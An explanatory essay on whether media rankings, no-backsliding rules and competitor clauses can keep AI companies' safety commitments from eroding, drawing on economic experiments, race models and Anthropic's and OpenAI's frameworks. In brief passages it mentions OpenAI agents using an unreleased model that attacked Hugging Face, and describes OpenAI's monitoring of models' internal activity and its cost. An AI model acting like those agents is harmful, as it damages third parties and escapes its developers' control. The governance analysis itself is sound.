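Axios also notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. They could grade every company lower than a different panel would. This would distort the ranking less than the grades, unless the reviewers also favour companies whose leaders share their worries.

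### When coverage makes safe conduct pay

A ranking can change a company's incentives only if someone acts on it. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, using a model in which media coverage is the only check on developers. The Future of Life Institute helped fund a workshop connected with the work.

Each developer in the model makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Each user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow a media outlet's recommendations. One kind of outlet investigates developers and is usually right, but following it has a cost. The other kind is free and no better than chance. Over time, developers and users tend to copy whichever strategies earn more.

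Let *x* be the share of users who follow the careful outlet, *q* the chance that it is right, *b* what a developer earns from each user who adopts its product, and *c* the extra cost of safety. Followers of the careful outlet adopt a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. All other users treat both kinds alike. It follows from the payoffs that safe conduct earns more when

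*x* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

In one of the model's settings, *b* is 40 and *c*, the cost of safety, is 10 (both multiplied by 100 for readability), and the outlet is right 90 percent of the time (*q* = 0.9). A safe developer then gains 32 from each careful user, so safety is profitable once 31 percent of users are careful. If the outlet is right only 60 percent of the time, the gain falls to 8, below the cost of 10, and safety is never profitable. If safety costs 35, it is unprofitable even when every user follows coverage that is right 90 percent of the time.

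Users' incentives limit how long this can last. In the same setting, a user gains 40 from a safe product, loses 80 from an unsafe one and pays 5 for careful coverage. With these payoffs, coverage is worth buying only when between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Users do better to avoid AI altogether when fewer are safe, and to trust every developer when more are, which lets unsafe developers back in. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found repeated cycles in which careful coverage made products safer, users stopped following it, and unsafe products returned.

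They also tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6 percent of them, the model settled into a state where all developers were unsafe and nobody adopted their products. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random, users and developers could escape that state.

The AI Safety Index's *q* is discouraging because its reviewers work mostly from what companies choose to disclose. A careful but secretive company may therefore rank below a careless one that writes good documents. The more often this happens, the closer the ranking is to random.

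The model also assumes that an unsafe product harms the person who uses it. But customers have much less reason to pay to find out whether a developer would stop training a dangerous AI system, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

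## What happens when commitments may only rise

Published rankings have done little to stop AI companies from weakening their pledges. A more direct method is a rule that each new pledge must be at least as demanding as the last. The Paris Agreement has such a rule for the climate pledges that countries submit every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the one before, but nobody enforces this. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) notes that more than half of the pledges updated around the 2021 Glasgow summit did not go further than the ones they replaced.

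Contributions in public goods games usually decline because people who give more than the others cut back. A rule against cutting back is appealing because it would prevent this decline.

But cooperative players also protect themselves by cutting back. In the four-player game described at the start, every unit in the pot pays 0.5 to each player. Suppose one player gives 50 units in the first of five rounds and the others never give anything. She gets back 25, so she loses 25. If she may cut back, she gives nothing from then on and loses no more. Under a rule that contributions may only rise, she loses 25 in every round, or 125 in all. To limit her possible loss to 25 under that rule, she would have to start with only 10 units.

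Economists call this kind of holding back the "ratchet effect". The name is confusing here because the effect might keep commitments from ratcheting upwards, so "caution effect" is clearer. The idea comes from research on centrally planned economies. If planners use a factory's output this year to set next year's target, the manager has a reason not to produce too much.

Companies in market economies can behave the same way. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, cite a study of a Japanese regulation that required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best one sold in a base year. Manufacturers held back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient sets.

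### Five rounds with and without the rule

Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) ran the fullest test of the rule in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*. They recruited 368 students through a laboratory in Cologne to play the four-player game online. Groups stayed together for five rounds, and each player received 100 new units per round. In half of the groups, players could not give less than they had in the previous round.

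The researchers also varied how often players made decisions. Some groups made one decision per round. Others made five, so that players could give in instalments and react to one another in between, though they could not take back an instalment within the round. The table shows the average contribution per player:

| | First round | Last round | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per round, no rule | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
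| One decision per round, with the rule | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions per round, no rule | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions per round, with the rule | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

The rule did not significantly change overall contributions, however often players decided. Deciding more often roughly doubled contributions, with or without the rule.

Although the averages were similar, players who decided once per round started high and ended low without the rule, whereas with it they started at less than half that level and climbed.

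Players cut their contributions more sharply than they raise them, which helps explain both paths. In the ordinary game with one decision per round, players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. If half of a group cuts by 17.2 and the other half raises by 6.2, the group's average falls by 5.5. The rule blocks the cuts but allows the increases, so contributions climb. But players who expect to be unable to cut later have a reason to give less at the start.

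How far players can lower their opening contributions before the rule reduces the total depends on the mix of players. Gallier and colleagues simulated groups drawn from a population in which half always gave nothing and half were conditional cooperators. The rule left total contributions unchanged if the cooperators opened at 41 percent of what they would have given without it. The real players opened at 45 percent, close to this break-even point.

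### Beyond the fifth round

Over the five rounds, players gave a total of 157.5 units each without the rule and 143.5 with it. But in the last round with one decision, players under the rule gave more than three times as much as players without it, so one could reasonably object that the experiment stopped too early. If everyone had repeated their last contribution in a sixth round, the totals would have been 168.6 without the rule and 179.1 with it.

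We can't just extend the lines, though, because players who expect a longer game have more reason to start low. The player who will risk no more than 25 units can open with 10 if the rule binds her for five rounds, but with only 5 if it binds her for ten. The increases may also stop. After the first round, contributions under the rule rose by less than 4 units per round on average, and in the simulations they levelled off because the conditional cooperators became more alike and the free riders never joined in. Contributions without the rule might also have fallen less by the fifth round if the players had still had many rounds left.

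The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers chose the number of groups to detect the effect of more frequent decisions. They calculated from the first sessions that they were very unlikely to detect a benefit from the rule, because the difference was so small.

### Players learn to be cautious

In Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment, the rule clearly did harm. The 340 participants in Magdeburg played in groups of four, and each had 100 units per period. Each additional unit cost the giver more than the one before, so a selfish player would give 15 units, while the group did best if everyone gave 90. Some groups had no rule, in others contributions could not fall, and in a third set they had to rise every period.

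Players gave an average of 45 units per period without a rule, 32 when contributions could not fall, and 30 when they had to rise. As in Cologne, contributions fell without a rule and rose with one, but the rise made up much less of the shortfall than in Cologne. If everyone had kept repeating their last contribution, groups whose contributions could not fall would have needed about 24 more periods to match the total given by groups without a rule.

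Experience may explain some of the difference. Each Magdeburg group played the five-period game five times, starting afresh each time. In the first game, players whose contributions could not fall opened with 31 units, compared with 58 for players without a rule. By the fifth game, these opening contributions had fallen to 21 and 49, respectively. Players whose contributions had to rise opened the fifth game with 16, almost exactly what a selfish player would give.

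Some of this caution came from having been exploited. Players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game gave significantly less in the next, but only if one of the two rules applied. Purely selfish players would have given the same total with or without a rule, so the standard economic model does not predict the harm, which came from discouraging people who would otherwise have cooperated.

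### Small steps

Players in Cologne who made five decisions per round gave an average of 17.7 units in the first decision of each round, far less than the 46.4 that players with a single decision gave in their first round. But their contributions shrank slowly, to 7.7 by the fifth decision, and added up to almost 60 units per round.

Giving in instalments is safer because a player who trusts the wrong people finds out before losing much. Without the rule, the gap between a player's contribution and the average of the others varied far less with five decisions than with one, with the middle half of the gaps spanning about 6 units instead of 35. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that negotiators could build trust through a series of small commitments, each depending on how the others had responded to the last.

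Small steps may also explain why players in two older experiments contributed more when they could revise their pledges only upwards. Gallier and Sturm describe these experiments, by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001), in which players could revise their pledges continuously until the round ended. Under the upward-only rule, a player could add a little, wait to see whether others followed, and then add more. Each round started from zero, so nobody had to carry a generous pledge into the next one.

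### A minimum for everyone

Another way to reduce the risk of going first is to make everyone start together. In Alt and colleagues' experiment, groups began by setting a common minimum at the lowest level any player proposed, much as in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment. From the second period on, contributions could not fall. The minimum was binding in some groups and only a suggestion in others.

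The game was the same as in Magdeburg, and the researchers combined their new sessions with the earlier data, for a total of 464 participants. The table scores contributions from 0, for what selfish players would give, to 100, for what would be best for the group:

| | First game | Fifth game | All five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 31 | 38 |
| Contributions may not fall | 35 | 19 | 25 |
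| May not fall, with a suggested minimum | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| May not fall, with a binding minimum | 42 | 55 | 49 |

The binding minimum doubled cooperation compared with the rule alone. It also did better than having no rule, though the evidence is weaker. The suggested minimum looked as promising in the first game but lost its advantage over the next few. When some players gave less than the suggested amount, others who had started out cooperative gave less too. Only 18 groups played with the suggested minimum, and its overall advantage over the rule alone was not statistically significant, so a small lasting benefit remains possible.

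The suggested minimum better matches the situation of AI companies, because no outside body binds them to a voluntary accord. If they behaved like these players, a shared minimum might hold for a while and then weaken once some companies visibly ignored it.

### Caution at Anthropic

No formal rule stops an AI company from weakening its own safety framework, but critics can create an informal one by treating every retreat as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a post defending Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. In the online discussion of the post, one commenter accused the company of breaking a promise that people had based career decisions on.

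The most direct evidence that such reactions can make a company cautious comes from the post itself, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and later led the rewrite, says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to see later loosening as inherently dishonourable. Players in Magdeburg may have had a similar reason to commit to less in the first period.

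This is Karnofsky's hindsight alone, and he did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025. Unlike the players, who knew exactly what each unit was worth to the group, he fears that a fixed promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard.

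His account suggests that Anthropic wrote its first policy as if no rule against backsliding applied. The policy started high and later came down, like contributions in the ordinary game. The new version starts lower. It omits the pause pledge and, as Williams and Freund point out, specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, whereas the old version specified them two levels ahead. Anthropic may have learned caution from experience, as the Magdeburg players did, but pressure from competitors could have produced the same change.

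### Vague promises about distant dangers

The caution effect might also explain why early safety frameworks said so little about the most dangerous future models. A company that feared being held to its promises would keep the most demanding ones vague. But Anthropic says it intentionally left its safety levels from 4 upwards largely undefined because it found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models that were still several generations away.

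A company that was merely uncertain and one that feared being bound would write much the same document at first. The uncertain company, however, should later fill in the details as the models came closer. Anthropic had promised to do this for level 4 but dropped the promise. It wrote that it could have defined levels 4 and 5 so as to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is evidence that the cost of the higher levels affected the 2026 rewrite, but it doesn't show that fear of being bound shaped the vague wording of 2023.

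A less ambitious promise may not be much of a loss, either. In the laboratory, the group did not get the units that cautious players held back, but a company may behave the same whether or not it makes a promise it would never have kept.

Karnofsky also argues that overambitious promises can make a company work less effectively. Staff prepared for level 3 with urgency because they could see how to meet at least some of its requirements. The level 4 goals seemed so remote that staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record. He is defending his own decision, but the argument is plausible when nobody at the company believes the target can be reached.

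### Small revisions and small steps

Anthropic now revises its policy much more often. The latest version lists four revisions in the first 29 months, including the complete rewrite of February 2026, and four more in the next four and a half months.

Anthropic's smaller revisions have both weakened and strengthened its commitments. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 protections, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its level 3 security was not required to stop. In April 2026, it gave the trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

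Anthropic's revisions differ from the frequent decisions that worked so well in Cologne. Those players added instalments that they could not take back within the round, while everyone else in the group was deciding too. Anthropic revises its policy alone and can remove commitments as well as add them. It says it made the changes after learning how the policy works in practice. That is a sensible reason to revise a policy often, but it is not evidence that frequent revisions lead rivals to trust one another or to promise more.

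Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of public goals, looks more like a series of small steps. On April 2, 2026, five weeks after introducing the roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch several unconventional security research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic may have met the two goals so quickly because they were easy or because the work was already well advanced. For the process to resemble the experiment, rivals would also have to publish such goals and raise them in response to one another.

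Anthropic's current policy includes something close to a no-backsliding rule. The company promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, although it could still revise the policy. It already knows what these protections cost, so promising to keep them is less risky than promising safeguards it has yet to invent. But if every new safeguard becomes permanent, a company may hesitate to introduce one, much as the Japanese manufacturers held back on their televisions. Anthropic has not reported any such hesitation.

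## How competition raises or lowers safety commitments

An AI company considering a costly safeguard has to guess whether its rivals will adopt it too. Researchers have built several models of this choice, and some companies have described in their safety frameworks how they would make it.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

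A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both teams know both figures, the weaker one takes no precautions, because losing is worth nothing to it, and scores 1.2. The stronger team can win only if its precautions are no greater than its lead of 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

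If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one can't tell how close its rival is. Its best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability, or 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. But the same ignorance would be harmful if the rival's capability were only 0.3, because a leader that knew this could choose complete safety and stay ahead, giving up only 1 unit of its 1.2-unit lead.

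If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same precautions, *s*. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to the maximum of 1. Precautions therefore fall as the number of teams or their enmity grows. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a few cases and gives the overall chance of disaster in percent:

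| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

When μ is 4, knowing rivals' capabilities nearly triples the danger, from 8 to 23 percent. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low, and such a team wins only if its rival's capability is low too. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close in capability, which happens more often. With less enmity the effect can reverse, as in the last row.

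Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a real race might reach this outcome gradually, as each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### Adding luck

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, although research often depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states racing to develop a military technology and gave the weaker one a chance. One side beats the other with probability

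1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between their scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 1, a side with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time. It wins 86 percent of the time if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20.

When luck plays a larger part in who wins, both sides are more careful, because cutting precautions improves their chances less. Luck also affects whether sharing information makes the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that the sides are far apart, and so have less reason to compete, outweighs the danger of discovering that they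 are close.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as developers become more certain how to make progress. AI companies plan large training runs months ahead and expect extra computing power to produce better models. This suggests that the race is fairly decisive. But customers can switch back when a rival releases something better, so a single lead rarely decides the race.

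Both models first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter too, the danger grew. Each side then carried the full burden of its own caution but shared the benefit, as in the public goods game. This version fits AI better, since a company can do harm without winning the race. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model OpenAI had not released.

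### Showing capabilities and showing safeguards

Companies may also find it easier to cooperate when they can see each other's capabilities. The two models treat the race as a single decision, but real companies choose repeatedly and can hold back as long as they see others doing the same. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

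AI companies often keep their best models private for months, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. With a four-month delay, a company that secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gains up to four months before anyone can respond.

All these results concern information about capabilities, which gives a company a reason to hurry if it shows that a competitor's model is ahead. Safety frameworks and rankings instead reveal mostly safeguards, which rivals can copy.

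One document can reveal both a company's capabilities and its safety measures. Rivals could learn from OpenAI's August 2026 statement about Astra's hacking ability that they might be behind. In the same statement, OpenAI described a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

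OpenAI estimated that monitoring models took about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. Rivals can use that figure to budget for a similar system or, if they are reckless, to estimate how much they would save by not having one.

Exaggerating capabilities can affect rivals differently from exaggerating safeguards. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States sped up instead. It had 40 missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. An AI company that exaggerates its capabilities could provoke its rivals in the same way. If it exaggerates its safeguards, it may lead conscientious rivals to improve theirs, but it also misleads the people who rely on its products.

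### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also increase spending on safety if the companies that sell a product pay for its accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. An agency loses money and reputation if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings.

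Safety training reduces these costs, so an agency that invests in it can also take customers from its rivals. Each agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers move between agencies. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The effect can be substantial. Suppose four businesses sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the training data halves the remaining accident costs. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each business wants about 41 percent more safety than would maximize their joint profits.

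More competition can also lower safety. Moving from two such businesses to four reduces the level of safety each one wants by about an eighth, because each sells less and has less to protect. The developer that supplies the model may also invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every business that uses the model but it can't charge them for the whole benefit.

Frontier companies are usually in the developer's position, but they also sell directly to the public, so they bear more of the cost of accidents than Tsoy's developer does. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency pays for losses caused by its chatbot's bad advice, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm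 is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition is therefore likely to strengthen commitments on faults that customers notice and weaken those on dangers that fall mostly on other people.

### Competitor clauses

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a provision that makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The clause works as a decision rule, because it tells the company what to do for each state of the competition. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out three scenarios:

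| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
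| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research is a plausible cause. For less capable models, the appendix makes only the promise that doesn't require a delay.

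Anthropic has no duty to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the most risk in this position. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors applies only if every relevant competitor has strong measures, so one careless company is enough to remove it.

Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals before either duty applies, and it admits that it will often have too little information to judge their position. Under its previous policy, by contrast, uncertainty about its own models counted in favour of the stricter protections.

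In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the three scenarios do not cover. It described the revision as mostly a clarification. The added sentence makes it harder to argue that the policy permits pauses only in the listed cases, but it commits the company only to consider pausing.

Anthropic may decide to go ahead with a model despite a high level of danger across the industry, partly on the grounds that competitors would create much of that danger anyway. It must then explain how competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

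OpenAI's competitor clause could allow competition to lower its safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this provision.

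The four conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than a promise to match the weakest company. Requiring a public acknowledgement is useful because it would make any weakening visible. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions. The clause may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

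Anthropic had a similar clause six months before OpenAI announced its own. Williams and Freund explain that the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, widened the first version's emergency exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in arguing for government action. Nothing shows that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but companies can imitate each other's exceptions as well as their promises.

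The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is less specific. The Future of Life Institute lists both, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It says some of these four companies cited conditions about competitors, but it doesn't name which ones.

### Three companies at levels 6, 4 and 2

The direction of a competitor clause matters because companies with different habits of matching end up in very different places. Suppose three companies have safeguards at levels 6, 4 and 2, and each can move to any level it likes. The table shows where they end up under three rules, first if they judge one another correctly and then if each company sees its rivals as one level lower than they are:

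| Each company matches ... | Correct judgement | Rivals seem one level lower |
|---|---|---|
| the best | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 5 |
| the average | 4, 4, 4 | 3.3 each after one round, almost 0 after six |
| the weakest | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 after one round, 0 each after two |

Matching the average leaves the total unchanged at 12, while matching the best raises everyone to 6 and no further.

Misjudging rivals does little harm when companies match the best. The companies at 4 and 2 think the leader is at 5 and climb to 5, and the leader stays where it is. Under the other two rules, the same error keeps lowering commitments. When companies match the average, the one at 4 thinks its rivals are at 5 and 1 and moves to 3.3, as do the other two. In the next round, each thinks its two rivals are at 2.3 and lowers its commitment again, although none wanted to be less careful than the others.

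The opposite error can push commitments upward. If companies match the best and see their rivals as one level higher than they are, they keep raising their commitments until the cost stops them. Outsiders might welcome exaggerated safety claims for this reason, but a company that discovered the exaggeration could start assuming the worst about its rivals, and commitments would then begin to fall.

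OpenAI's clause would limit the decline but not prevent it. If the company at 2 released a high-risk system, a company at 4 with such a clause could lower its safeguards. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the company at 4 would have to stay above 2. But if it mistook the rival's level for 1, it might drop to 1.5, below the rival's actual level.

Suppose a company at level 2 had Anthropic's clause, and a strong argument for safety required level 5. If its highly capable rivals were at levels 6 and 4, the company would have no duty to delay, because one rival would be below level 5. If that rival rose to 5, the company would have to delay until it caught up, though Anthropic's wording leaves open whether that means reaching 5 or 6. If the company still believed the rival was at 4, it would wrongly conclude that it need not delay.

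*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of which rule people follow under competition. The experiment paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance 1 step, or develop unsafely and advance 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

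The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would lead players to choose more safely, but they found no difference between the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In the full statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on which factors the analysis included.

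Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test the findings. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company endangers other people. Still, the results fit the earlier public goods experiments, in which people responded to what others did. They suggest that a company will find it hardest to stay careful when it is losing to a careless rival. In that situation, Anthropic's clause imposes no delay and OpenAI's permits weaker safeguards.

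### From a pause pledge to a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 with this situation in mind. It had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to Williams and Freund, this implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. The clause about less careful rivals, which was in a footnote, made the pledge conditional, but many readers took the pledge to be binding.

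The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for the more dangerous models:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and advise governments on detecting threats | Make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get dangerous help, probably with security able to resist state-level thieves |
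| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states, malicious insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

A company could do everything in the middle column and still fall short of the right-hand column. Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry on the most advanced models but can't guarantee how safe they will be.

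Williams and Freund describe the change in Anthropic's policy as a move from strict rules that it was allowed to relax to weaker rules that it promises to strengthen. In principle, both policies could lead to the same safeguards, since each would require strong protections if every rival was careful and allow weaker ones if a rival was reckless. They differ most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because the strict rules then applied under the old policy but do not under the new one.

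Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

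Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, but those tests didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Without clear evidence of danger, Anthropic had a weak case for asking others to join it.

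Governments were also less interested in safety than Anthropic had expected. The company said that some protections were beyond any one company's reach, and cited security against the most capable state attackers as an example. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic referenced, judged that such security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

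These arguments support different changes. If a safeguard is impossible for one company, it makes sense to stop promising it, but the company could still promise not to build the model that needs it. Only the argument about falling behind supports dropping that promise too.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic and its three rivals a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks in general. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies had once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures but now planned to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

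Williams and Freund warned in March that other companies might treat Anthropic's decision as an excuse. The institute's finding does not show that this happened, because it covers changes from different dates, and OpenAI announced its clause ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Both companies could have been responding to the same competition. Several of the leading companies later weakened the pledge that companies had been most reluctant to make in their frameworks.

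### Whether a company should pause alone

Williams and Freund, who criticize Anthropic's change, argue that a lone pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act together. A report that admits high risk is unlikely to cause the same alarm if the company releases the model anyway. They also say that a company that believes there is a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

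They nevertheless accept the central defence, that the collective action problem is real, and many people inside the industry agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the employees who signed July's open letter on pacing AI development acknowledged that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on why the rivals are careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a capability of 1.5 beat a rival with a capability of 1.2, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader could instead publicly bind itself to complete safety, its score would drop to 0.5. The rival could then win with a precaution level of just under 0.7, and would have no reason to choose a lower one. The leader would lose the race, but the chance of disaster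 would fall to about 30 percent.

A rival that is careless by nature might instead take precautions of 0.2 whatever the leader does, which gives it a score of 1.0. The leader can still beat it with precautions of just under 0.5, at about a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the leader insists on complete safety, the rival wins and the risk rises to 80 percent. Anthropic's argument holds for this rival, but not for one that cuts corners only because it is afraid of losing.

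Armstrong and colleagues did not study such public commitments, and the example leaves out serious objections to a pause of a year or more. A real leader that stepped back could lose the money and the models it needs for safety research. A third company might also be close behind, so the rival would still have to hurry.

They are less serious for a short pause. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It acknowledged great cost and delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required adequate safeguards during development for a model at the highest danger level, so the delay partly followed from the framework. Anthropic postponed a training run of its own in the autumn, although its policy no longer contained a general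 pledge to pause.

Both companies therefore accepted delays of weeks or months without a guarantee that their rivals would do the same, though making a dangerous model safe might take longer. Anthropic could have kept a pledge to pause alone for a limited time and publish its reasons before resuming. That would have capped how far it could fall behind a careless rival while giving the others a chance to slow down too.

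## Pledges that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, but its rivals could not verify this. From outside, a company that has stopped training looks much like one that is quietly working on its next model. Players in most of the laboratory experiments could see what everyone had given, but AI companies mostly see one another's announcements.

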